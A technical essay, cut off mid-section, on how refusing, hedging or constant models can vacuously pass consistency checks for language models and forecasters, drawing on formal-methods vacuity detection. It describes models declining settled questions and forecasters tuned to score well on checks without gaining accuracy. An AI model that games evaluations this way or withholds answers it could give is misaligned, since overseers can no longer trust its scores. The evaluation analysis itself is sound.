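# Vacuous satisfaction of consistency specifications by refusing, hedging and constant models

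## What consistency specifications require and how a model can pass them while saying nothing

A consistency specification is a set of rules about how a model's answers to related questions must fit together. Under one common rule, a model that answers "yes" to a statement must answer "no" to its negation. Researchers write such rules for language models, forecasting systems, chess engines and credit-screening models, usually because nobody has the correct answers to compare against. A program that declines every question can satisfy many of these rules, and so can one that always returns "50%", though neither gives its user any useful information. Anyone who writes a consistency specification, or who reads that a model passed one, therefore has to establish that the model passed by giving informative answers, as well as count violations.

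### Three rules about a museum

Suppose a user asks a language model whether the statement "The museum is open on Monday" is true, and the model can answer "yes", "no" or "decline". The user also asks about the statement's negation ("The museum is not open on Monday"), a paraphrase ("Monday is one of the museum's opening days") and a consequence ("The museum is open on at least one day of the week"). The four answers constrain one another whether or not the user knows when the museum opens.

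Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put constraints of this kind into a general form. If a relation P holds among the inputs, then a relation Q must hold among the correct answers, and a model is consistent when Q holds among its own answers too. The "if" part is the question relation and the "then" part is the answer condition. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the same form for systems that answer with a probability between 0 and 1. Here are the museum rules in both versions, with A for the original statement, B for the related one and p for the model's probability:

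| Rule | Question relation | Answer condition, yes/no | Answer condition, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | B means the same as A | A and B get the same answer | p(A) = p(B) |
| Negation | B is the negation of A | one gets "yes", the other "no" | p(A) + p(B) = 1 |
| Consequence | if A is true, B is true | if A gets "yes", so does B | p(A) ≤ p(B) |

An unguarded consistency rule applies to every pair of related questions and treats "decline" as one more answer to check. A guarded rule applies to a pair only if the model answered both questions, so a refusal cannot violate it. If the model answers "yes" to a question about Monday and declines to answer the paraphrase, it violates the unguarded paraphrase rule but not the guarded one.

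The choice of guard can change the reported violation rate. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, to decide bail for 1,560 suspects, and then for altered versions of each suspect with a better or worse criminal record. A worse record should never turn a NO into a more lenient answer. The prompt demanded YES or NO, but some replies were undecided. Counting those replies, 78 cases (5%) contained a violation at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. Only 10 of the 78 involved a switch between YES and NO, so the rate falls to 0.6% if undecided replies are excluded.

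### Three uninformative models

An uninformative model is one whose answers carry no information about the subject of the question. Three simple kinds are enough to test the museum rules. A refusing model declines every question, a constant model gives one fixed answer such as "yes", and a hedging model gives every question the same noncommittal answer, such as a probability of 0.5.

The refusing model passes the unguarded paraphrase rule because it declines both the original statement and the paraphrase, so its answers match. It also passes the consequence rule, which requires something only after a "yes", because it never says "yes". It fails the negation rule, which requires one "yes" and one "no". With a guard, a rule applies only when the model answers both statements in a pair. The refusing model never does, so it passes every rule.

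A small change to the answer condition can have the same effect as a guard. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses problems in which a set of premises makes a hypothesis TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN. Negating the hypothesis swaps TRUE and FALSE and leaves UNKNOWN unchanged. This is correct, since premises that don't settle whether the museum is open on Monday don't settle the negation either. But a program that always returns UNKNOWN also obeys this rule perfectly. It would even be right on about a third of the 204 validation items in FOLIO, a benchmark of such problems, since the reported error counts imply that 69 of them are undetermined. The first step of Huang and colleagues' method excludes this case by accepting a consistent pair of answers only if at least one is TRUE or FALSE.

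Their baseline results suggest that the refusing model is not far-fetched. Under a strict prompt without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned UNKNOWN on 75.5% of the items, and on 72.6% of those that the premises do settle. (Huang and colleagues warn against taking this as the model's best performance.)

The always-"yes" model answers every question, so guards make no difference to its results. It passes the paraphrase and consequence specifications but fails negation, because it affirms both that the museum is open on Monday and that it is not. The always-"no" model gets the same three results. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) measures similar behaviour in real models under the name "repetition under negation", where a model's answer to the negated question is equivalent to its answer to the original.

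The hedging model passes the paraphrase rule because 0.5 = 0.5, the negation rule because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the consequence rule because 0.5 ≤ 0.5. Any constant probability c passes paraphrase and consequence, but negation requires c + c = 1, so 0.5 is the only constant that passes all three. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster stuck at 50% passes their paraphrase and negation checks. Imel and Qi (2026) make the same observation in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* and add that this forecaster has a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever the outcome. Brier loss is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better.

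| Model | Paraphrase | Negation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "decline", unguarded rules | pass | fail | pass |
| Always "decline", guarded rules | pass | pass | pass |
| Always "yes", either reading | pass | fail | pass |
| Always "50%", either reading | pass | pass | pass |

Scores like these can rank an uninformative model above an informative one. In tests by Paleka and colleagues, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, broke the negation rule on 58% of the question pairs drawn from prediction markets. They counted a violation when the error was at least as bad as giving 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation. Imel and Qi found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave a claim and its complement probabilities that summed to 1.18 on average over 2,304 cases. A program that always prints 0.5 would commit no violation in either test, because its two probabilities always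 sum to 1.

A model can also get a perfect numerical consistency score by refusing to answer. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) had models compare items pair by pair, for example by date. It defined inconsistency as the smallest number of a model's claims that must be removed to eliminate all contradictions, divided by the number of possible pairs. A model that makes no claims has none to remove and scores a perfect 0, while DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, scored 3.68% on one set of 20 items. A model that always answers "earlier" gets the worst score the formula allows, much as a model that always answers "yes" fails negation. The experiment avoids rewarding refusal because it requires an answer for every pair, but the formula could reward it if reused on a model that may decline.

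A model that is useful overall can also satisfy a particular specification vacuously, meaning that some part of the specification makes no difference to the result. In *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) wrote 30 properties for models trained on six datasets and found violations of 24. Four of the remaining six held because the input feature in question almost never affected the model's output. One of these four required that a defendant's predicted risk not fall when the record is changed to mark the person as a repeat offender. The models hardly used that entry, so they were almost constant with respect to it and satisfied the property vacuously.

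### Why anyone tests consistency

Consistency testing is most useful when the correct answers can't be looked up. Fluri and colleagues tested chess engines that play better than any human, forecasts of future events, and legal decisions, where a court that jails a suspect never learns whether that person would have reoffended. In their World Cup example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model gives less, the tester knows before the tournament starts that at least one of the two numbers is wrong, though not which one.

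Consistency may also serve as a proxy for accuracy before questions resolve. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, and they compared consistency with forecasting skill on questions whose answers were already known. The correlation with Brier score was as high as 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on prediction-market questions and −0.36 on questions generated from news articles. The correlation therefore depends heavily on the rule, and it describes forecasters like those in the sample. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 would be far from any such trend, because it never violates the negation rule but has the Brier score of random guessing.

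Researchers also test consistency because they cannot directly observe what a model believes. In simulations of public opinion, researchers let language-model agents report probabilities to each other and treat each number as the agent's opinion. Imel and Qi argue that this interpretation itself needs testing. If the reports for a claim and its complement do not sum to one, the number depends partly on the wording the agent received. Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency checks could one day expose dishonest answers, assuming that a model can stay consistent more easily when it tells the truth.

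Violating a sound rule proves that a model has made an error, but passing does not prove that it is correct, as Fluri and colleagues state. In *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025) use definitions that make every accurate response consistent but allow consistent responses to be inaccurate. When they repeated the same cybersecurity question and compared the replies, Bloom, an open language model, returned identical text every time. It was perfectly consistent, but they left it out of the plots because the check gave no useful information about it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model whose "world" puts every country at the North Pole, each one square metre in size, without any contradiction.

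### Why the rules need more than one run

Formal methods, the part of computer science that specifies and verifies systems mathematically, has a vocabulary for rules that compare answers. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) record each run, or execution, of a system as a trace, the sequence of states the system goes through, and model the system as the set of all its traces. For the museum model, a trace can be just one question and its answer. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in the set. "Each reply is 'yes', 'no' or 'decline'" is a trace property because a tester can judge each run by itself.

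The negation rule is not a trace property. If it were, there would be a set of acceptable runs such that a model obeys the rule exactly when all its runs are in the set. A model that answers "yes" to "open" and "no" to "not open" obeys the rule, so the run ("open", "yes") must be in the set. A model with the opposite answers also obeys the rule, so ("not open", "yes") must be in the set. But then a model that answers "yes" to both would pass, because both its runs are in the set, even though it breaks the rule.

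What does the job is a hyperproperty, which Clarkson and Schneider define as a set of sets of traces. It accepts or rejects the system's whole collection of runs at once. A standard example from computer security is observational determinism. Leaving out the details of time and secrecy, the formula in Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, amounts to this:

for all runs π and π′: if input(π) = input(π′), then output(π) = output(π′).

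Replacing "the inputs are equal" with "the inputs mean the same" gives the paraphrase rule. Rules that begin "for all runs" are universal. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Hahn, 2016) also describes existential rules, which require that some run exists. The three museum rules are all universal. They forbid certain combinations of answers and, in their guarded form, never require the model to answer.

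The museum rules are k-safety properties, an especially manageable class of hyperproperties. At most k finite traces are enough to demonstrate any violation of a k-safety property, and no later run can undo the violation. The negation rule is a 2-safety property because two answers are enough to show that a model broke it. Christakis and colleagues contrast two rules for a bank's credit-screening model. The rule that the bank should deny a loan to a person with no income is a 1-safety property, which a tester can check one applicant at a time. The rule that a person the model turned down should still get no loan after a drop in income is a 2-safety property. They needed 20 runs for a simulated moon lander subject to chance, ten on the original terrain and ten on an easier one.

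Clarkson and Schneider proved that any k-safety hyperproperty of a system reduces to an ordinary safety property of k copies of that system running side by side. Test software takes a similar approach. In the specification language of Christakis and colleagues, a "requires" clause states the question relation, a block of code calls the model as often as necessary, and an "ensures" clause states the answer condition for all the calls together. One of their answer conditions has a guard, so it applies only when the model classifies a blurred image of a handwritten digit correctly. The model must then classify the sharp version correctly too. A classifier that outputs "7" for every image always satisfies this condition.

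If a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, the tester has to choose between comparing single answers and comparing averages. Imel and Qi give the example of reports that are 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, independently for a claim and its complement. The average reports are both 0.5 and sum to one, but the sums of individual pairs differ from one by 0.3 on average. A model that answered every question this way would pass a negation test on averages.

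### When declining is the right answer

Refusing or hedging is sometimes the right response. *RefusalBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that answer from a supplied text, includes the question "Who was late?" about a sentence in which Anna tells Beth that "she should remind her that she was late". The expected response is a refusal because the sentence is ambiguous. Similarly, a model with no information about the museum is right to decline all four questions, and a model asked for the probability that a fair coin lands heads should answer 0.5.

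Pushing a model to commit can also cause errors. The method of Huang and colleagues re-examines UNKNOWN answers with further questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0%, but it also raised the number of undetermined items on which the model wrongly chose TRUE or FALSE from 13 to 21. UNKNOWN is the right label for the 69 undetermined FOLIO items, and a specification should let a model use it there. But the negation rule gives a perfect score both to a model that returns UNKNOWN on those 69 items and solves the rest, and to one that returns UNKNOWN on all 204.

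## Running uninformative models through the specification first

A tester can check whether a specification accepts uninformative models before querying the real model. The tester already knows what an uninformative model would output, so the check takes only a short program, and can often be done by hand. If a program that always outputs "50%" passes, then passing does not distinguish the real model from that program, and the specification needs another condition.

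### The rule for constant models

For constant models there is a general rule. A model that always answers c passes a consistency rule exactly when the answer condition is true with c written in every place. The proof takes two lines:

1. Whichever related questions the tester picks, the answers are c, c, …, c, so the answer condition receives the same input every time.
2. If the condition is true of that input, no group of questions violates the rule, and if it is false, every group does.

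The answer c can also be "decline", written in the same places, with or without a guard. The proof also shows that a constant model's violation rate on any exact rule is either 0% or 100%, so finding it doesn't require sampling questions.

### Ten checks for forecasters

Paleka and colleagues test forecasters with ten rules, including the three museum rules. The others involve compound and conditional questions. The But rule, for example, splits "A or B" into two cases that can't both happen, A and "B but not A". ExpEvidence requires the forecast for A to equal the average of the forecasts for A given B and given not B, weighted by the probability of B. The last two columns of this table are not in their paper; they come from substituting c into each published condition.

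| Check | Answer condition | With c in every place | Constants that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 2c = 1 | 0.5 only |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(B) | c = c | all |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) | c ≤ c | all |
| AndOr | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 2c = 2c | all |
| And | max(p(A) + p(B) − 1, 0) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B)) | max(2c − 1, 0) ≤ c ≤ c | all |
| Or | max(p(A), p(B)) ≤ p(A or B) ≤ min(1, p(A) + p(B)) | c ≤ c ≤ min(1, 2c) | all |
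| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B but not A) | c = 2c | 0 only |
| Cond | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | c² = c | 0 and 1 |
| CondCond | p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B) = p(A and B and C) | c³ = c | 0 and 1 |
| ExpEvidence | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × (1 − p(B)) | c = c² + c(1 − c) | all |

The constant 0.5 passes seven of the ten checks and fails But, Cond and CondCond. The constant 0 fails only Negation. No constant passes all ten, because Negation requires 0.5 and But requires 0. Negation and any one of the three checks that 0.5 fails are therefore enough to exclude every constant. The other six checks exclude no constant, however many question pairs the tester generates for them.

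Paleka and colleagues' own remark about "simply forecasting 50% probability for all questions" names only three of the seven checks: Paraphrase, Negation and ExpEvidence.

An average over all ten checks can hide the three failures. Paleka and colleagues score each group of answers with an arbitrage metric, which treats the probabilities as a market maker's prices and measures the guaranteed profit a trader could make from them. By their definitions, the constant 0.5 scores about 0.170 on But, 0.069 on Cond, 0.185 on CondCond and 0 on the other seven checks, an average of 0.042 (again a calculation that they do not give). That is better than o1-mini, which averaged 0.06, but worse than gpt-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, which averaged 0.030 on the news questions. The constant violates 30% of the groups if each check has equally many, while o1-mini violated about 46% of those built from prediction-market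 questions and 48% of those built from news.

The checks catch random answers much better than steady ones. With no tolerance for small errors, a program that draws a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for each question satisfies the Consequence check half the time and the And check one time in six. It practically never satisfies a check that requires an exact equation. For comparison, o1-mini violated And on only 24% of the prediction-market groups. A tester who tries only random answers may wrongly conclude that the specification excludes uninformative models, when steady ones can still satisfy it.

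### A forecaster that tosses coins

The Negation and But checks together exclude every constant forecaster. Two slightly more elaborate forecasters still pass all ten checks. Neither comes from Paleka and colleagues, but readers can check both against the conditions above.

The coin-toss forecaster treats each basic question as an independent fair coin and works out compound questions by logic. It gives 0.5 to A and to B, 0.25 to "A and B", 0.75 to "A or B" and 0.25 to "B but not A". Learning about B doesn't change its forecast for A. The all-false forecaster assumes that every basic statement is false, so it gives 0 to A, 1 to "not A" and 0 to "A or B". Its forecast conditional on something it considers impossible could take any value; here it answers 0.

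| Check | Coin-toss forecaster | All-false forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Paraphrase | 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 = 0 |
| Consequence | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 0 ≤ 0 |
| AndOr | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75 + 0.25 | 0 + 0 = 0 + 0 |
| And | 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.5 | 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0 |
| Or | 0.5 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0 |
| But | 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25 | 0 = 0 + 0 |
| Cond | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| CondCond | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0 × 0 × 0 = 0 |
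| ExpEvidence | 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 0 = 0 × 0 + 0 × 1 |

Both forecasters need enough skill with language to recognise a paraphrase, spot which statement in a pair is the negated one, and see that a long question is a conjunction. A perfect result on the ten checks is therefore evidence that a model can parse questions and combine probabilities, but not that it knows anything about elections or epidemics. Paleka and colleagues expected that a forecaster without a consistent world model would find it hard to be consistent under a variety of checks. The coin-toss forecaster has a consistent world model, or very nearly, but that model contains no information about the world.

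On basic questions, the coin-toss forecaster has a Brier score of 0.25, the same as random guessing. The all-false forecaster loses 1 on every statement that turns out true and 0 on the others, so its Brier score equals the share of true statements, which can look excellent when the events are rare. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the expected score of a forecaster that always states the correct base rate b as b(1 − b), which is 0.0475 when 5% of the events happen. The all-false forecaster would score 0.05 on the same questions. A tester who adds an accuracy score to exclude uninformative models should therefore compare it with a base-rate forecaster's score on the same questions, not with 0.25.

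The coin-toss forecaster has one flaw that a further rule could expose. Suppose A is "more than 15 infections per 100,000 people" and B is "more than 10". Then "A and B" means the same as A, but the forecaster gives "A and B" a probability of 0.25 and A a probability of 0.5. Paleka and colleagues' ten checks don't include this comparison, since their Consequence check covers only A and B. The flaw is easy to fix by listing the possible outcomes, giving each the same probability, and answering every question by adding up the probabilities of the outcomes in which the answer is yes.

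After that repair, more rules of the same kind can't help. A sound rule of probability holds for every probability distribution, or else it would convict forecasters who had made no mistake. An uninformative forecaster can choose one distribution at the start, ignore all evidence and answer every question from it, and it will satisfy any sound rule that anyone adds. (A yes/no model that labels statements arbitrarily and then follows logic can do the same.)

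### The strictest version of the test

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) comes close to testing all the rules at once. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that some probability distribution produces it, exactly when no Dutch book exists against it. Andrews and Sarkar compute the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty, so that models can be evaluated and trained without knowing the correct answers.

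Their questions concern the next day's return on a stock, which must fall into one of four ranges. They asked fifteen models about all 14 events built from those ranges, leaving out the impossible event and the certain one. A model that always answers 0.5 does worse than all fifteen. It prices each of the four ranges at 0.5, so a bettor who sells a quarter-unit of each collects 0.5 and pays out 0.25 whatever happens. The guaranteed profit is 0.25, compared with at most 0.199 against the fifteen models, for Mistral Small 3.2.

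A forecaster could ignore the return history and give each range a probability of 0.25, any two ranges 0.5 and any three 0.75, for every stock on every day. Its probabilities come from a single distribution, so the guaranteed profit would be zero, better than the 0.002 of GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model in the test. Its Brier score over the 14 events would be 3/14, or 0.214, regardless of the outcome. The real models scored between 0.197 and 0.216, so it would not rank last on accuracy. These figures for the two uninformative forecasters are calculated from the published design; Andrews and Sarkar did not include either as a baseline. They do say that coherence is not accuracy, and give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%.

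Of the fifteen models, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between guaranteed profit and Brier score. The uniform forecaster would not fit this trend.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) adds a partition rule, which says that if exactly one of several events must happen, their probabilities must sum to 1. With three or more events, a model that always answers 0.5 gives a sum of at least 1.5 and a squared error of at least 0.25. Yuan and colleagues measured an average squared error of 0.224 for a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 with web search, which is only a little better than the constant model. A model that always answers 1/3 satisfies the rule for every three-way partition but fails Negation.

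### Which checks went with accuracy

If a constant forecast of 0.5 passes seven checks and fails three, those three might also be more informative about real forecasters. Paleka and colleagues, whose data allow a rough comparison, tested eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, most of them both with and without written reasoning. Each forecaster answered 5,000 groups of questions, 500 per check, except o1-preview, which got only 50 per check because of its cost. The groups came from 242 resolved questions on the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold and from 1,000 questions generated from news articles.

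The best single check was Cond, at 0.92 on the prediction-market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. Sorting the ten checks by whether the constant 0.5 passes them, and averaging the published correlations, gives this:

| Questions and metric | Seven checks that 0.5 passes | Three checks that 0.5 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets, arbitrage | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Prediction markets, frequentist | 0.54 | 0.75 |
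| News, arbitrage | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| News, frequentist | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The frequentist metric measures how many standard deviations the answers lie from what a noisy but honest forecaster would give. The difference has the same sign in all four rows and is large on news questions. This evidence is only suggestive. There were only about fifteen forecasters, and the same ones appear in every correlation, so the four rows are not independent confirmations. There are also exceptions. On the prediction-market questions with the arbitrage metric, the And check, which every constant passes, reached 0.68, while the But check reached only 0.20. The three checks also differ from most of the others in requiring exact equations about compound events, which could explain the difference regardless of how constants score.

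Before computing the correlations, Paleka and colleagues removed forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, because including them would have made the results look more favorable to their hypothesis. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 scores exactly 0.25, so this filter would not have removed it.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows how checks that any model can pass distort an average. It measured guaranteed betting profit on small open models, pooling results across rules on negation, paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity (if A is larger than B and B than C, then A is larger than C). Dragonevskiy committed in advance to dropping the project if the median stayed below 0.05 for every model. All the medians did, at 0.024 for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and practically zero for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions.

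On a second look, Dragonevskiy found that a model giving confident but empty answers automatically satisfies the paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity rules, and that these rules had pulled the median down. On Russian yes/no questions, the 1.5B model's median score for negation alone was 0.472. That score is half the distance between 1 and the sum of the probabilities of "yes" for a question and its negation, so a model certain of "yes" both times would score 0.5. On a typical pair, the model therefore came close to repeating its answer. The table of constants predicts this. Once But, Cond and CondCond are dropped or don't apply to the constant models, Negation is the only one of the ten checks that both "always yes" and "always no" fail. The 7B model, whose pooled score was nearly perfect, was close to certain almost everywhere, although the test included statements about invented things.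 This alone doesn't prove that its answers were empty, since a well-informed model would also be certain about capital cities, but it does mean that the low pooled score can't show that they weren't.

The same sorting helps interpret other published results. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) ran Paleka and colleagues' checks on Qwen3-8B before and after training it to forecast. On the arbitrage metric, violations fell by 15% overall. They fell by 75% on And, 67% on Consequence and 33% on Paraphrase, all of which any constant passes, but rose on Negation. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two consistency measures, one of them for chains in which each outcome implies the next. A constant satisfies every such chain for the same reason that it satisfies Consequence. These results don't suggest that the models gave constant answers,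 but a reader has to look at the accuracy results for evidence that they didn't. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests frontier models on the law of total probability, which is the ExpEvidence rule and which every constant passes, but it uses questions with exact correct answers and reports accuracy separately.

### Making a forecaster more consistent

A forecaster can also score better on a consistency check without becoming a better forecaster. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to see how much better such a forecaster can score. It takes a question, writes a related one, such as its negation, and asks an underlying model both. It then replaces the two answers with the consistent pair that gives a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the original answers. If two paraphrases receive 0.7 and 0.4, both answers become 0.555. The program returns the new answer to the original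 question, and it can repeat the procedure on its own output.

This does not make the result consistent by construction. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that. ArbitrageForecaster then answers about 0.55 to the first and 0.65 to the second, because it compared each with a different partner. Using all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question, and repeating that to a depth of four would cost about $2,500 per question even with gpt-4o-mini. Paleka and colleagues therefore tried only a few combinations. These are the results on news questions after four rounds:

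| Tuned on | Score on the tuned check | Average over ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gpt-4o-mini) | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every version improved on the check it was tuned on. Accuracy improved slightly in two cases and got worse in the two that involved Negation, and Paleka and colleagues conclude that there was no reliable gain. The version tuned on Negation alone had a worse ten-check average than the constant 0.5. Its scores also got worse on And and AndOr, where a constant would have been perfect, so it had not simply drifted towards 50%.

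Removing a contradiction can make a forecast worse. Dragonevskiy extends a known result that moving a group of probabilities to the nearest consistent set always lowers the total squared error over the group, whatever happens. But the total includes the related questions, so the answer to the original question can still get worse. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent pair is 45% for both. If 40% was right for the first question, the correction makes that answer less accurate.

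Their measurements suggest how this could happen systematically with negations. The GPT-5.1 forecaster had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their complements, so averaging the two mixes a better forecast with a worse one. Nobody has reported whether gpt-4o-mini had the same weakness.

Yuan and colleagues also compared two methods that remove every violation. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts made it 4.0% worse. Their preferred method, a smaller model trained to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them, left some violations in place but improved the Brier score the most, by 9.3%.

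### Precedents in software testing

Programmers can test software without knowing its correct output by running it on related inputs and comparing the results. Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced this method, called metamorphic testing, in 1998, and Paleka and colleagues cite it as a forerunner of their checks. A sine program, for instance, should return the same value for x and π − x and opposite values for x and −x, but a program that always returns 0 also passes both tests.

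The remedy is mutation testing, in which the tester deliberately alters the program and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they do not depend on whatever the alteration changed. Researchers later applied this idea to model checking, where software proves that a system satisfies a specification. *Vacuity in Testing*, by Ball and Kupferman, describes a specification as covering a state of the system if changing the value of a variable in that state makes the specification false. Other versions disable one branch of the system at a time. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi (2002) relate coverage to the fraction of alterations that a set of properties would detect.

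Sorting, an example Ball and Kupferman mention, illustrates the problem. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification is missing the condition that the output must contain the same items as the input, which ties the output to what the user supplied.

Running a constant model through a consistency specification is mutation testing with the largest possible alteration, since it replaces the entire system. ParaRel, a benchmark of paraphrased factual statements, includes such a baseline, which always gives the most common answer. Smaller alterations are also useful, and they take little computation once the real model's answers are saved. A tester can overwrite every answer on one topic with 0.5, or with "decline", and recompute the score. If the score stays the same or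 improves, the specification does not cover the model's answers on that topic.

In Paleka and colleagues' results for news questions, gpt-4o-mini's average violation was 0.014 on the seven checks that a constant answer of 0.5 passes. Overwriting all the model's answers with 0.5 would improve that score to 0. On But, Cond and CondCond, the average would rise from 0.066 to 0.142, so only those three checks would detect this alteration. The alternative is to alter the specification instead, by substituting into its formulas, and check whether the unchanged model still passes.

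## Checking whether a pass is vacuous

Engineers who verify computer chips have altered specifications in this way since the 1990s. They run a model checker, which proves or disproves that a design satisfies a formula on every possible run. They write the formula in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The usual example describes a device that hands out access to a shared resource:

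always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a grant.

If the device never receives a request, the "if" part is false at every moment, so the formula is true even if the device has no circuitry for granting anything. Beatty and Bryant called this problem antecedent failure (the antecedent is the "if" part) in a 1994 paper on verifying a microprocessor. A refusing model passes a guarded rule for the same reason.

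### Which parts of a formula matter

Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, working at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, turned this observation into a general definition, which they set out in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001):

- A subformula *affects* a formula in a given system if some replacement for the subformula changes whether the system satisfies the formula.
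- A system satisfies a formula *vacuously* if it satisfies the formula and at least one subformula does not affect it.

In a system without requests, the formula stays true if we replace "eventually there is a grant" with "there is never a grant" or "eventually there is a fire". The grant part therefore doesn't affect whether the formula is true in this system, so the pass is vacuous.

Taken literally, the definition asks the tester to try infinitely many replacements. Beer and colleagues get by with one, using a property called polarity. A part of a formula has positive polarity if it stands under an even number of negations, and negative polarity if the number is odd. "If p, then q" means "not p, or q", so p is negative and q is positive. Weakening a positive part, so that it is true in more situations, can turn the whole formula from false to true but never from true to false. Weakening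 a negative part does the reverse. If a system satisfies a formula, the tester can check a positive part like this:

1. Replace the part with "false", the strongest possible statement, and run the model checker again.
2. If the system still passes, it would pass with any other replacement too, because no replacement is stronger than "false". The part does not affect the formula.
3. If the system now fails, "false" is itself a replacement that changes the result, so the part does affect the formula.

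For a negative part, the tester substitutes "true" instead. In the example, replacing the grant part with "false" leaves "there is never a request", and replacing the request part with "true" leaves "at every moment, a grant is still to come". A device that ignores its inputs and issues grants on a timer, the hardware counterpart of a constant model, satisfies the second formula. It therefore satisfies the original vacuously, however many requests arrive.

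The original IBM method covered a limited class of formulas and tested selected subformulas. Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*, extended it to every subformula of a much larger temporal logic. Each subformula tested requires one more run of the model checker, so the total computation can grow in proportion to the length of the formula. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to help write security properties for chips, cites their theorem in this form: a subformula does not affect a formula if and only if substituting "true" and substituting "false" give the same result. If the subformula occurs several times and the tester must replace all the occurrences together, checking whether it affects the formula is co-NP-complete for CTL, a widely used temporal logic. Nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems.

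### What the witnesses revealed

When a system fails an altered formula, the model checker can often return a counterexample, a run on which the altered formula is false. For "there is never a request", the counterexample is a run that contains a request. The system satisfies the original formula on every run, so this run must also contain the grant. Beer and colleagues call such a run an interesting witness. By using the model checker once more, the engineer either finds that the pass was vacuous or gets an example of a run that satisfies the original formula non-vacuously.

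At IBM, about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design. Those passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the engineers' assumptions about the inputs). Inspecting the witnesses exposed problems in about 10% of the formulas that passed non-vacuously. These figures come from one company's chip projects and can't predict how often a language model will pass vacuously. Still, the 10% is a good reason to read some passing cases even when the vacuity check finds nothing.

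Ball and Kupferman give a small example of a vacuity check that uncovers a bug. A circuit must acknowledge each request immediately or within two steps. It passes tests on three input sequences that together use every transition in the circuit, which would normally count as thorough. But the tests never exercise the part of the specification for an acknowledgement without a new request. Testing that part with a single request followed by silence reveals the bug: the circuit never acknowledges the request, because it can acknowledge an old request only when another one arrives.

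### Three substitutions in a guarded rule

A guarded rule about two questions has the same shape as the request formula:

for all runs π and π′: if related(π, π′) and answered(π) and answered(π′), then compatible(π, π′).

The question relation and the guard are negative, and the answer condition is positive. A tester who has a passing model and its saved answers can check each part in turn.

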